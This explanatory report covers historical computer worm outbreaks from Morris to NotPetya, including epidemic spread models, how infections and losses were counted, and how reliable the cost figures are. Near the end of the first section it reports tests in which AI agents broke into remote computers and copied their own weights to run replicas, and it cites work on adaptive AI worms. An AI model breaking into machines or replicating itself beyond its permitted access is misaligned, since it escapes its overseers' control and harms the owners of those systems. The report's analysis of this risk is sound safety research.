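# Peak damage of major computer worm outbreaks from Morris to NotPetya, and what it implies for self-copying AI

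## What is a computer worm, and what limits how far it spreads?

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network, without attaching itself to another program. Each copy then does the same, so one release can infect thousands of computers with no further effort from the person behind it. The first worm to gain wide notice broke out on 2 November 1988, when the Internet had a little over 60,000 computers. Two of the costliest, WannaCry and NotPetya, broke out in 2017.

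*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) traces the word "worm" to the "tapeworms" in John Brunner's 1975 science fiction novel *The Shockwave Rider*, a name that researchers at Xerox PARC borrowed for programs that travelled between machines doing useful work. Spafford defines a virus as code that adds itself to other programs and cannot run until somebody runs the host program, whereas a worm runs by itself. Worms can therefore spread faster, since a virus usually has to wait for a person to do something. The distinction is not always clear. ILOVEYOU, which spread by email in 2000, needed people to open an attachment, but most writers still call it a worm.

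A worm also needs a way in, usually a vulnerability, which is a software flaw that lets an outsider make the program do something it should not. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the AI policy research centre GovAI, points out that finding the flaw and writing the exploit are separate tasks that need different skills. A patch is a software update that removes the vulnerability, and a zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch when an attacker first uses it.

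A worm can spread widely without a zero-day, because vendors take time to write a patch and users then take time to install it. Some users delay through neglect and others through caution, since a patch can break things. Many organisations save up several patches and test them together before installing any.

Some worms also have a payload, which is the part that does something other than spread, such as encrypting files.

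### How worms differ

*A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) classifies worms by how they find targets, how they travel, what activates them, what they do on arrival and who releases them.

Many worms find targets by scanning, which means trying network addresses in order or at random. Scanning is simple, but it looks so unlike normal traffic that defenders can spot it easily. The 1988 worm instead read the names of neighbouring machines from files on each computer it reached, because the Internet was then so sparse that nearly all random guesses would have missed. Other worms could use a list of victims that the author prepared beforehand, or query a server that keeps such a list for legitimate purposes. A passive worm waits for other machines to contact it, which is slow but produces no unusual traffic during the search for victims.

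The carrier is how a worm's code travels to a new machine. Some worms send their whole code along with the attack. Blaster, in 2003, first broke into the victim machine and then had it download the rest of the code over a second connection. A worm can also hide inside ordinary messages, but this is useful only if its way of finding targets is equally hard to notice.

How fast a worm spreads depends heavily on what activates it. A worm that needs someone to open an attachment may not run for days. Others start when a user logs in or restarts the machine, or when a scheduled task such as an automatic updater runs. The fastest worms exploit a service that is always on, so they start as soon as they arrive.

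Weaver and colleagues found that worms with no payload, or one that did not work, were by far the most common. This reflects a selection effect, since a worm can still spread with a faulty payload but usually not with faulty spreading code. Working payloads included back doors for later access, spam relays, floods of traffic aimed at chosen websites, document theft and data erasure.

People have created worms for reasons ranging from curiosity to hostility. The 1988 worm was an experiment that escaped, and a student had proposed ILOVEYOU as a thesis project before its release. Weaver and colleagues listed extortion by encrypting data and attacks by one state on another's economy as possible future uses of worms, and both happened in 2017.

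A worm's carrier, activation and payload are independent, so its author can replace a harmless payload with a destructive one without changing the code that spreads the worm.

### How an outbreak grows

The standard model of a worm's growth comes from epidemiology. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) applied it to Code Red, a worm that infected web servers in July 2001. Let N be the number of vulnerable computers, meaning those the worm can infect, and a the share of them infected so far. Let K be the number of vulnerable computers that one infected machine finds and infects per hour at the start, when almost none are infected.

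At any later moment there are N·a infected machines at work. Each now makes only K·(1 − a) new infections per hour, because a share a of the machines it hits already have the worm. In a short time dt the number of new infections is therefore N·da = N·a·K·(1 − a)·dt, and dividing by N and dt gives

da/dt = K·a·(1 − a).

Early on, 1 − a is close to 1 and growth is exponential, with a doubling time of ln(2)/K, or about 0.69/K. Later, 1 − a shrinks towards zero, and so does the growth rate. The solution is a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T))), where T is the time when half the population has the worm. Its graph over time is a stretched S.

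A hypothetical example shows how lopsided the S-curve seems during an outbreak. Suppose one of a million vulnerable machines is infected at the start and K = 0.69 per hour, so infections initially double every hour.

| Hours since release | Machines infected | New infections in the past hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – |
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 15 | 32,000 | 16,000 |
| 20 | 510,000 | 170,000 |
| 24 | 940,000 | 50,000 |
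| 30 | 999,000 | 900 |

After ten hours, only one machine in a thousand has the worm. Ten hours later half of them do, and four hours after that nearly all do. Doubling K would halve these times without changing the final number of infected machines. Making the population ten times larger, with K held fixed, would delay the halfway point by only three hours and twenty minutes.

If a worm guesses addresses at random, K is the number of guesses per hour times the chance that a guess hits a vulnerable machine, so K rises with the number of such machines. Patching half of them in advance therefore reduces both the number of machines the worm can infect and the speed at which it spreads. Staniford and colleagues fitted K = 1.8 per hour to Code Red's main outbreak and about 0.7 to its return on 1 August, and inferred from the drop that a little under 40 percent of the originally vulnerable servers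 were still vulnerable.

Real worms' doubling times vary widely. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that Slammer, a worm of January 2003, doubled every 8.5 seconds. Estimates can differ even for a well-studied outbreak like Code Red, for which the same group gives a doubling time of 37 minutes elsewhere, while a K of 1.8 implies 23 minutes.

### What slows a worm down

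In the simple equation, every outbreak ends with a equal to 1, so the limit is the number of vulnerable machines, which can be a small part of those running the software. Code Red infected about 360,000 computers at a time when, by an estimate that Weaver and colleagues cite, some 10 million ran the Microsoft web server it attacked.

Getting all the way to that limit takes some generous assumptions. K never changes, nobody patches or cleans anything, no machine goes offline, and every infected machine can reach every vulnerable one, as if firewalls did not exist. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, dropped several of these. In their version people remove machines from the outbreak, both infected ones (by cleaning or disconnecting them) and vulnerable ones (by patching), while K falls as the worm's own traffic clogs the network. Write I for the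 number of machines currently spreading the worm, S for the number still open to it, β for the infection rate per pair of machines and γ for the share of infected machines that people clean or cut off each hour. Then

dI/dt = (β·S − γ)·I.

The outbreak grows only while β·S is larger than γ. At the start β·S equals K, so a worm whose K is below γ, the cleaning rate, never spreads widely. In the invented case, the worm would have stopped at a handful of victims if owners had dealt with infected machines within an hour on average. Zou and colleagues think most worms end this way, unnoticed.

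The two models give different estimates of how far Code Red spread. Staniford and colleagues concluded that the worm had found nearly all the vulnerable servers by the evening of 19 July, while Zou and colleagues put the share at about 60 percent. The lower figure comes from a model whose parameters Zou and colleagues chose to match the data, so it is not a measurement. But a solid observation supports their model. Scanning by infected machines declined during the last hours of the day, before the worm's built-in stopping time, and more than 150,000 of some 350,000 infected machines had already stopped scanning. The simple equation cannot produce a decline, and Zou and colleagues say that forecasts based on it will always overestimate the spread and the damage.

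Congestion slowed Slammer's spread. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm's growth followed the S-curve closely for about three minutes, then flattened abruptly because new copies had to compete with old ones for the same bandwidth and some networks had collapsed under the load. Slammer still infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

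Sites can try to block a worm by disconnecting from the network or, less drastically, by filtering its traffic. But measures that depend on people take hours to work, so they do little against a worm that spreads in minutes. In 1988 many sites disconnected from the Internet to keep the worm out, which also cut them off from the mailing lists that carried the instructions for stopping it. Within an hour of Slammer's release, many sites were blocking its traffic, which was unusually easy to recognise, but by then the infections had already happened and the filters could only reduce the load on the network.

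Flaws in a worm's own code can also limit its spread. In the first version of Code Red, an error in the random-number generator made every copy try the same sequences of addresses, so the worm grew only linearly and did not spread far. A corrected version appeared six days later and caused the well-known outbreak. Slammer's generator also had errors, but they did not protect its victims. The 1988 worm repeatedly infected the same machines until some could do no work, which revealed its presence.

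A worm's code can also limit its spread, by design or by accident. Code Red stopped spreading at a fixed hour. WannaCry had a kill switch, a condition that stops a worm from acting. It quit if a certain web domain answered. Infected machines can also stop spreading a worm for a while and then resume. In *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models*, Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues (2022) ran WannaCry in a virtual network. A model that included this dormant state and recovery fitted their 15 recorded runs better than the simpler epidemic models did. Those runs cover spread inside a local network, so they are weak evidence about spread across the Internet.

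### Reach and harm

The harm a worm does is separate from its reach, the number of machines it gets into. A worm without a payload can enter every vulnerable computer in the world without destroying anything on them.

Witty did far more damage per machine than Slammer, though it infected fewer machines. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines and carried no malicious payload. The trouble it caused, including cancelled flights, came from traffic and disabled databases. Witty, a worm of March 2004, infected at most 12,000 machines. It repeatedly overwrote random parts of the hard disk until the computer failed (Shannon and Moore, 2004, *The Spread of the Witty Worm*).

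The two quantities affect each other. Reach alone causes some harm by congesting networks, and a payload that wrecks its host also removes a machine that was spreading the worm. Half of Witty's hosts had gone inactive within twelve hours, and Shannon and Moore believe this was mainly because the payload had crashed them. These losses did little to limit Witty's reach, because it had infected most of its vulnerable population in the first 45 minutes.

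Halstead and Righetti single out data-damaging worms, which encrypt, wipe or corrupt data, because recovering from them is likely to be slower and harder than recovering from a jammed network. They estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. These losses are serious but far too small to threaten civilization.

The limited spread of past worms has become interesting again because AI systems can now copy themselves. In tests by the research group Palisade Research, AI agents broke into remote computers, copied their own model weights (the files of numbers that make up an AI model) onto them and started working replicas. The success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent in a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

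How well the old outbreaks predict the spread of self-copying AI depends partly on N, the vulnerable population. A worm with one fixed exploit has a fixed vulnerable population, and a single patch shrinks it for every copy at once. Halstead and Righetti limit their risk estimates to worms that cannot rewrite their own code after release. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a preprint of June 2026, describes a prototype without that limitation, which works out a new attack for each target from what it finds there. For a program like that, N can grow as well as shrink.

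The damage worms did between 1988 and 2017 can be interpreted in two ways. Congestion, patching, disconnection and error may be strong limits that would also hold back self-copying AI. Or these limits may never have been properly tested, because no worm combined the aim of doing unlimited harm with the ability to do it.

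## How are infections and losses counted, and how reliable are the figures?

Judging how strong the limits on past worms were requires infection counts and cost estimates for each worm. Researchers have good infection counts for some worms. The cost estimates are much less reliable, and those for the worms of 1999 to 2004 may be too high by a factor of ten or more.

### Counting infected machines

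A worm that guesses addresses at random sends most of its probes to unused addresses. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to contact these, so researchers can count infected machines by recording who sends traffic to a large block of them. Moore, Shannon and claffy did this in *Code-Red*, using a block that held one in every 256 Internet addresses and two smaller ones. A machine infected with Code Red sent about 11 probes a second, so on average one reached the large block every 23 seconds, and few machines could go unnoticed for long. The researchers counted a machine only after it had probed at least two unused addresses, because a single stray packet could come from an attack that forges its return address. They found about 359,000 infected addresses on 19 July 2001.

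This method works less well if the worm probes some addresses more often than others. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that attacked the same servers that August, sent one probe in eight to a fully random address and the rest to networks near its host. Email worms don't probe addresses, so the method cannot detect them.

Counting addresses can also overstate the number of infected machines. Between 2 and 16 August, Moore and colleagues saw two million addresses spreading Code Red, but never more than 143,000 in any ten minutes. Much of the gap arose because some Internet providers gave customers a different address each time they connected, so one infected computer could appear under many addresses. In some networks, the total number of addresses over the two weeks was up to fifteen times the largest number active at once.

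Shared addresses cause the opposite error. An office or home router can put many computers behind one public address, so they look like a single machine from outside. Moore and colleagues tried to identify such routers by their higher rate of probes, but individual machines varied too much in speed for this to work. Many of the infected machines also seem to have been office computers that people switched off at night. No ten-minute window would have caught them all, which is another reason the peak of 143,000 is probably too low. The researchers concluded that address counts are not accurate over periods longer than a day.

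Researchers can also count infections with a sinkhole. Some worms make infected machines contact a particular web domain, for example to fetch instructions, and researchers who take control of that domain can log every machine that connects. This also works for worms that spread by email or inside company networks. But a sinkhole misses machines whose firewall blocks the connection. Changing and shared IP addresses also distort its count, unless the worm's messages include an identifier for each machine.

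When neither method is available, people extrapolate from a few sites. Halstead and Righetti use a figure of 500,000 NotPetya infections in Ukraine, which originated with an anonymous expert at a Ukrainian security company who based it on what he had seen while helping several large enterprises. The security firm ESET put Ukraine's share of infections at 75 percent, which gives about 670,000 worldwide, though an error in either number would change that total.

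The counts for the big email worms are also rough. Halstead and Righetti cite press reports that ILOVEYOU infected 50 million computers within ten days in 2000, and that SoBig, a 2003 worm that sent spam from infected computers, infected tens of millions. They give no count for MyDoom, a January 2004 worm that used infected computers to flood the websites of Microsoft and the software company SCO with traffic. Companies that filter email can count infected messages, but one computer may send thousands of them, and many recipients never open the attachment.

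### What a loss figure includes

A worm causes direct losses to the organisations it infects and indirect losses to their customers and suppliers. Both can include lost revenue, legal costs and insurance costs. Infected organisations also have to clean or replace their machines.

Clean-up costs are the easiest losses to measure, but even they require judgement. In *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks*, a study for the US Congress, Cashell, Jackson and colleagues (2004) ask how much of an equipment upgrade to charge to an attack if the company had already planned the upgrade and only brought it forward. Measuring lost staff time also requires judgement. Employers pay idle workers the same wages as before, so the loss is what those workers would have produced, which each company has to estimate for itself.

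Lost revenue is harder to interpret, because a company's loss may be someone else's gain. Suppose a worm stops a factory for a week and it misses $10 million in sales. Customers buy $6 million worth of goods from a rival instead, and $3 million worth from the factory a month later. The factory's revenue for that week is down $10 million, but only $1 million in sales has disappeared. Society loses what buyers and sellers would have gained from those missing sales, and also suffers the delay and inconvenience. After NotPetya, the German company Beiersdorf said that €35 million of sales had moved from the second quarter of 2017 to the third. Clean-up, by contrast, uses labour and equipment that could have done something else, and Halstead and Righetti count all of it as a loss to society.

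Some estimates include the same losses twice. The British security firm mi2g, whose figures dominate the record for the early 2000s, counted both business interruption and falls in share prices. In theory, a share price reflects the profits investors expect, so a fall in the price already includes some of the lost business.

Estimates can also be too low. Companies that admit to a breach risk lawsuits and lost customers, so many keep quiet. Others do not know what they lost. In a 2003 survey by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI, 75 percent of respondents reported financial losses from computer crime, but only 47 percent could quantify them.

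### The early estimates

Before 2005 most of the widely quoted totals came from mi2g and an American firm, Computer Economics. *Lies, damned lies and anti-virus statistics* (Leyden, 2002) reports that Computer Economics consulted antivirus companies, governments and large firms, estimated how many people had received a virus, and used that to estimate how many machines it had infected. It then applied a standard cleaning cost per machine and added lost productivity. Antivirus companies objected that most businesses had no idea what a virus had cost them, so an outsider could hardly know. They also pointed out that patching is part of a system administrator's normal job. The firm's vice president called its total for 2001 accurate but would not say how accurate.

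mi2g disclosed less. In early 2004 it defended its estimate of $38.5 billion for MyDoom in a letter printed in The Register's *Counting the cost of cybergeddon*. The letter mentions sampled evidence from companies, schools and home users, and the judgement of experienced professionals, but gives no formula and no number of infected machines. It does break the total down by country, and the breakdown is hard to believe. Britain's loss is between $10.3 billion and $12.7 billion, not far below that of the United States, which had an economy about five times as large. Germany's is under $1 billion, though its economy was bigger than Britain's.

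By June 2004, mi2g's figure for MyDoom had apparently changed. Donelan (2004) quotes it as $22.6 billion in *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, a post to a mailing list for network operators. The two figures may cover different variants of the worm. In *mi2g issues absurdly precise guesstimates* (2005), Vmyths mocked the firm for putting the world's digital losses in 2004 at between $456,134,500,000 and $557,497,700,000.

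The evidence is also against the letter's claim that such estimates, though not an exact science, work well as a relative indicator. Cashell and colleagues compared the growth in losses between 1997 and 2003 according to three sources. Losses doubled in the survey by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI, quadrupled in the figures from Computer Economics, and rose a hundredfold in those from mi2g. The three sources did not measure exactly the same thing, but that can hardly explain such a wide gap.

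The table gives estimated losses from four email worms, in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The last column comes from *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026), the most complete collection of such figures.

| Worm | A low estimate | Computer Economics | mi2g | Johansmeyer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa (1999) | over 0.08 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.3 |
| ILOVEYOU (2000) | "hundreds of millions" | 8.75 | 8.75 | 15 |
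| SoBig (2003) | over 0.5 | 1.10 | 30.91 | 37 |
| MyDoom (2004) | 4 | – | 38.5 | 38 |

The low figure for Melissa, more than $80 million in damage, is a minimum that the worm's author and prosecutors agreed on in his plea agreement. It was not measured, so the true loss could be higher. The figure of over $1 billion appears in a list on the website Techopedia, which gives no source or calculation for it.

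For ILOVEYOU, Government Executive's *Experts* (2000) reports estimates of $3 billion and $7 billion made in the month of the outbreak. Three years later, a Business Week article put the damage at hundreds of millions of dollars. If the worm did infect 50 million computers, damage of $15 billion would be $300 per computer, and the Business Week figure would be less than $20 per computer.

The SoBig estimates are the furthest apart. At a single hearing in November 2003, recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Computer Viruses* (2003), one congressman put the damage at over $500 million, another at no less than $3 billion and a third at almost $30 billion. A fourth said that all of that summer's worm attacks together had cost nearly $2 billion. None of the four had measured the damage. *Testimony of Richard D. Pethia*, a written statement to the hearing by the director of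 a centre that coordinates responses to computer attacks, attributes the $500 million figure to Business Week and other media.

The highest loss figures for SoBig look implausibly high for a worm that mainly sent email and slowed networks down. About 171 million computers were on the Internet at the time, according to the same hearing, so a loss of $37 billion would average more than $200 per computer, including those that were never infected.

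Estimates that agree may have a common origin. Computer Economics and mi2g give the same figure for ILOVEYOU, and mi2g's figure for Code Red, $2.62 billion, is the one Computer Economics had published in January 2002. For Nimda, a 2001 worm, Johansmeyer found estimates of $635 million on Yahoo Finance and $1.5 billion on Techopedia. Both match figures from Computer Economics, which gave the lower one in 2002 and the higher one in 2003, so the two estimates probably come from one firm that revised its figure.

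### Johansmeyer's dataset

Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher, has tried to build a database of losses from cyberattacks like the ones insurers keep for natural disasters. He includes attacks that cost at least $800 million in today's money and hit a significant number of victims. He excludes attacks on a single company, however costly, such as the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax. The $800 million threshold includes two more events than a $1 billion threshold would.

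Johansmeyer's *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes* describes an earlier version of the dataset, which had 21 attacks since 1998 with a total loss of $310 billion in 2023 dollars. Seventeen were worms. The 2026 version has 24 attacks and draws on 93 estimates from 20 sources. SoBig and MyDoom have the largest losses in both versions, at about $73 billion each in 2025 dollars.

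These two rankings depend heavily on how he picks among conflicting estimates. Halstead and Righetti cite a 2023 footnote in which he said he took the higher one. He now averages estimates that are close together and otherwise uses the source he finds most credible. He still often ends up near the top of the range, because he trusts mi2g, whose numbers tend to be the highest. For SoBig, he had one group of estimates around $30 billion and another around $37 billion, and chose the second because it included mi2g's. His range for SoBig does not go below $30 billion, although the 2003 hearing, one of his sources, includes figures of $500 million and $3 billion. For Melissa, he drops the $80 million estimate as an outlier, though the worm would not qualify for the dataset if its damage were anywhere near that amount.

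He gives two reasons for trusting mi2g. The context of its estimates suggests to him that the firm used some method, and other experts thought it worth criticising. The second reason is weak, because those critics accused mi2g of exaggerating and the firm sold security services.

Johansmeyer acknowledges that information on methods is "virtually non-existent", that many estimates come from popular media and company blogs, and that his choices are subjective. In *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?*, the slides of a talk, Johansmeyer (2026) calls the figures for the early years debatable. His argument can hold even if the losses are considerably exaggerated, because he wants to show that cyberattacks cost little compared with natural disasters, and smaller losses would strengthen that conclusion. By his figures, all 24 attacks together cost only slightly more than the natural disasters of 2024.

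The same exaggeration seriously distorts comparisons between periods. The least reliable estimates are concentrated in the years up to 2004, so the dataset cannot show that SoBig or MyDoom did more damage than NotPetya, or that the cost of the worst worms later fell. Halstead and Righetti try a rough correction. They accept the dataset's figure for 1999 and multiply it by 1.6, the growth by 2003 in the Computer Security Institute and FBI survey. This puts the total cost of major attacks in 2003 at about $4 billion, whereas mi2g's data imply $120 billion. The survey's respondents were not a random sample, and the 1999 figure is itself doubtful, so the $4 billion is only a plausible alternative. Still, Halstead and Righetti say they would not be surprised if the estimates from before 2005 were too high by a factor of ten or more, and they do not try to produce better ones.

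The most reliable numbers are infection counts made by monitoring unused internet addresses during the first day of an outbreak, which exist for Code Red and Slammer. For worms that lasted for weeks, the number of machines active at one time is more reliable than the running total of infected addresses. Infection counts for email worms are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. Dollar figures from before 2005 are useful mainly as rough upper limits. Loss estimates for the 2017 worms are somewhat more reliable, because the main estimate for NotPetya starts from costs that named companies reported, but even that estimate is accurate only to within a factor of a few.

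## What did the Morris worm of 1988 damage?

The Morris worm slowed or crashed computers at many American research centres in November 1988. Most of the centres were clean again within two days, and the worm destroyed no data. Its total cost was probably between a few hundred thousand dollars and $10 million, but nobody counted the machines it infected.

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year computer science doctoral student at Cornell University, began writing the worm in October 1988. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, he wanted to show how weak network security was. He meant the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and attract no attention. He released it on 2 November from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide that it came from Cornell. The code had no mechanism to halt the spread,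 so Spafford thought it unlikely that Morris had intended only a small test.

### How it got in

The worm had four ways into a computer, and two of them exploited software flaws. Sendmail, a program that delivers email, had a debugging mode that let a sender address a message to a set of commands instead of a person, and the receiving machine would run them. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), by two members of the MIT team that analyzed the worm, reports that several people had already warned the software's developers at Berkeley that this mode was on by default. The other flaw was in fingerd, a program that answers requests for information about a machine's users. It set aside 512 bytes of memory for each request and never checked the request's length. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the excess overwrote part of the program's working memory, giving the worm control.

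The remaining two methods relied on people's habits. Users could list other computers as trusted, which let anyone logged in there under the right name enter without a password. The worm used these lists to move between machines. It also guessed passwords. Unix computers kept passwords scrambled in a file that anyone could read, so the worm could scramble its own guesses and look for matches without any failed logins. It tried variations on the user's name, then a built-in list of 432 words, then the computer's own dictionary. Some sites told Spafford that this kind of guessing quickly broke more than half their passwords.

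The worm had several ways into a machine, so it could survive a partial fix. On the afternoon of 3 November, staff at Purdue University found that it had reinfected machines where they had already repaired sendmail.

However, the worm could run on only two types of computer, Sun 3 workstations and VAX machines, both with versions of Unix derived from Berkeley's. Spafford (1988) notes in *The Internet Worm Program* that Ohio State University escaped completely because the worm could find only other types of machine there. The University of Pennsylvania later found 210 attempted infections in its logs, all unsuccessful.

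### Why it overloaded machines

Morris wanted only one copy of the worm on each computer. Each new copy therefore checked whether another was already running there, and if so, one of the two, picked at random, quit. An administrator could have exploited this rule by running a fake copy that made real ones quit, so Morris programmed about one copy in seven to keep running regardless.

One in seven was far too many, because Morris had badly underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machine. A computer in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 attempts to infect it through the fingerd flaw in seven and a half hours. If all had succeeded, the one-in-seven rule alone would have left about 32 copies running.

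Programming errors made the problem worse. A copy that lost the draw did not quit until it had collected a list of targets and tried many passwords. When several copies arrived within a few seconds, or the machine was slow to respond, the check could fail and leave extra copies running indefinitely. Those copies slowed the machine further, which made the next check more likely to fail. Morris had also relied on routine shutdowns to clear the worm, but these happened only every week or two, and the copies piled up within hours.

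Administrators measure how busy a Unix machine is by its load average, roughly the number of processes waiting for a turn on the processor. A gateway machine, which connects a local network to the wider one, normally had a load average below 10 outside working hours. At the University of Utah, the load average reached 100 within about an hour of infection, and Princeton's main computer crashed at a load average of 68.

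### Where the figure of 6,000 came from

Most accounts say the worm infected 6,000 of the 60,000 computers on the Internet. *The Morris Worm*, a thirtieth-anniversary retrospective, gives both numbers without a source.

The figure of 60,000 computers is fairly solid, since it comes from a talk Mark Lottor gave to Internet engineers in October 1988, a few weeks before the outbreak. The figure of 6,000 infections has a much weaker basis. On the evening of 3 November, a Boston television crew interviewed two MIT officials, who said that the Internet had 60,000 computers and estimated that the worm had infected 10 percent of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis call that rate "a pure guess", though one that seemed reasonable at the time. Reporters applied it to the whole Internet and got 6,000. Some explained the calculation, but many wrote only that the worm had infected at least 6,000 machines.

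The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, was more careful. Its 1989 report *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* says the worm had "reportedly infected up to 6,000 computers". GAO explains that there was no official estimate, partly because no organisation was responsible for making one, and that other sites did not necessarily have the same share of vulnerable machines as MIT.

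GAO also cites an unnamed Harvard researcher who had questioned users over the Internet and thought that 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer and computer security expert then at Harvard, wrote in his 1989 book *The Cuckoo's Egg* that he had surveyed the network and found 2,000 infected computers within fifteen hours. That is the midpoint of GAO's range, so the two estimates may well come from the same survey, in which case they do not confirm each other.

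Other experts gave vague or changing figures. Seeley wrote of "hundreds or thousands of computers" in *A Tour of the Worm* (1989). Spafford first put the share at less than 5 percent, which would be under 3,000 machines, but his *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003) gives 3,000 to 6,000, citing only "some estimates".

One report from the time suggests Stoll's count could be too low. Paul Flaherty of Stanford wrote that the worm had reached most of the university's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. Taken literally, this means more than 1,250 infections at Stanford alone, which would leave few of Stoll's total for the dozens of other sites. But Flaherty was writing two days after the release and may have been guessing too. The true number was probably in the low thousands. It could have been 6,000, but no measurement supports that figure.

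### What it cost

The main losses were computing time and the staff hours spent restoring machines. Many sites disconnected as a precaution, so they lost service whether or not they had the worm. The Defense Communications Agency closed the mail links between the military's unclassified network and the main research network for almost a day. By the evening of Friday 4 November, two days after the release, most sites had removed the worm, and most machines were back online by the following Tuesday. GAO heard that some sites had still not reconnected almost a month later, and Spafford attributes such delays to doubts about whether the systems were secure.

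There are three sets of dollar figures, from different sources:

| Estimate | Who produced it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $72,500 and $100,000 | NASA's Ames Research Center and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | each site's own loss, mostly staff time |
| $200 to more than $53,000 | cited by the Second Circuit, which does not name the estimators | the cost of dealing with the worm at each site |
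| $100,000 to $10 million | the Harvard researcher cited by GAO | total losses |

These figures are hard to reconcile. The two laboratories' losses are both well above $53,000, so the court's range either excludes them or is based on a different way of counting costs. Together they total $172,500, which is more than the researcher's minimum of $100,000 for the whole Internet, so that minimum is too low unless both laboratories overestimated.

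His maximum of $10 million is harder to check. If 3,000 machines were infected, the top of his range, it would be about $3,300 per machine, which seems high for two days of disruption, though many of these computers served dozens of people each. The trade paper *Network World* also published a figure of $98 million in downtime. Even with 6,000 infections, that would be more than $16,000 per machine, so it deserves as little trust as the inflated totals for later email worms. A $10 million loss would be about a thousandth of NotPetya's, before adjusting for inflation.

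The worm also did less damage because the Internet in 1988 mainly served researchers. The military kept its classified and operational systems separate, and the worm did not reach them. Eichin and Rochlis recall that some reporters seemed disappointed to learn that few banks and companies were on the network.

### What it did not do

GAO found that the worm caused no lasting damage. It did not delete or change files, intercept private mail, reveal passwords or corrupt databases.

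The code supports this finding. Spafford compared three reconstructions of the program, which agreed in all but the smallest details. Apart from the files it needed to copy itself, the worm wrote nothing to disk, and it sent no information from the machines it infected. It was written to occasionally send a single byte to a computer at Berkeley, possibly to throw suspicion on people there, but a bug prevented this from ever working. The MIT team also found no hidden code set to cause damage later.

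Spafford warned that his conclusion held only if there had been a single version of the worm. Nobody had systematically compared copies from different sites. An attacker could have released a harmless version widely and sent a more dangerous one to a few chosen targets, though Spafford thought this very unlikely.

GAO also reported that computer experts it consulted believed a few changes to the program could have caused widespread harm. They said a slightly improved version could have erased files or altered data unnoticed for weeks.

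There is good evidence that more destructive code would have been easy to add. The MIT team kept its reconstructed source code private because it feared that someone would insert "a new, destructive line or two" and release the worm again. The worm could also have reached more machines. Its fingerd attack worked only on VAX computers, but three Purdue graduate students wrote a version for the Sun 3 in less than three hours. Spafford said he could easily think of several dozen people able to write a more virulent worm with fewer mistakes.

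A destructive version of the worm could have deleted many users' files fairly easily, but to wipe entire systems it would usually have needed extra code that Morris had not written. The worm almost never had an administrator's full control of a machine. When it entered through fingerd, it could change only what that program could change, and when it guessed a password, it had only that user's rights. Even when it guessed an administrator's password, it made no special use of it.

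The experts' other scenario, a worm that stays hidden for weeks, required fixing the overload that revealed the worm. A working limit on copies would have reduced the immediate harm and given the worm more time to spread. Someone would probably still have found it eventually, since it left stray files and strange log messages on some machines.

### The response

Researchers at Berkeley published a first set of countermeasures by 5 a.m. on 3 November, less than twelve hours after the outbreak began, and had patches for both software flaws that night. A team at Purdue found a simpler defence, which was to create a directory called "sh" in the folder where the worm assembled itself. This stopped the worm from running because the worm needed that name for its own file.

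Getting the advice to people was harder. Morris had contacted a friend at Harvard, Andrew Sudduth, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 a.m. with three correct steps for stopping the worm. The message then sat for about twenty hours at a mail relay that was out of service for most of the crisis. Administrators did not know whom to tell about infections, and Los Alamos National Laboratory received contradictory instructions and had no Unix expert on site to judge between them. Some computer makers still had not supplied patches more than a month later.

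Morris's prosecution became a test case for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, he argued that prosecutors should have had to prove he intended to cause a loss. The Second Circuit disagreed, ruling that intent to enter the computers without authorisation was enough.

On 8 November the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, held a meeting to review the outbreak. Participants credited the quick recovery almost entirely to Unix experts who already knew one another, and recommended a permanent centre for such emergencies. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, then founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. GAO dates the founding to mid-November, but Spafford says DARPA acted only after an unrelated break-in on 29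 November.

CERT began with a coordination centre of five people and more than 100 outside specialists on call. Its job was to coordinate responses to attacks and share information about vulnerabilities and patches. It could recommend that a site install a patch but could not require it.

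## What did the fast worms Code Red and Slammer disrupt?

Code Red (July 2001) and Slammer (January 2003) interrupted websites, cash machines, airline check-in and an emergency call centre. Most outages lasted hours, and the longest lasted a few days. Nearly all the disruption came from the traffic the worms sent while searching for computers to infect. Neither worm erased data, but Witty, a much smaller worm of March 2004, did destroy data.

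### Code Red's two versions

Code Red attacked a flaw in Internet Information Server, Microsoft's web server software. The security company eEye published the flaw on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later, more than three weeks before the main outbreak. The worm was programmed to spread from the 1st to the 19th of each month, flood the White House website with traffic from the 20th to the 28th, and then go dormant. It also put the message "Hacked by Chinese" on some of the websites it infected.

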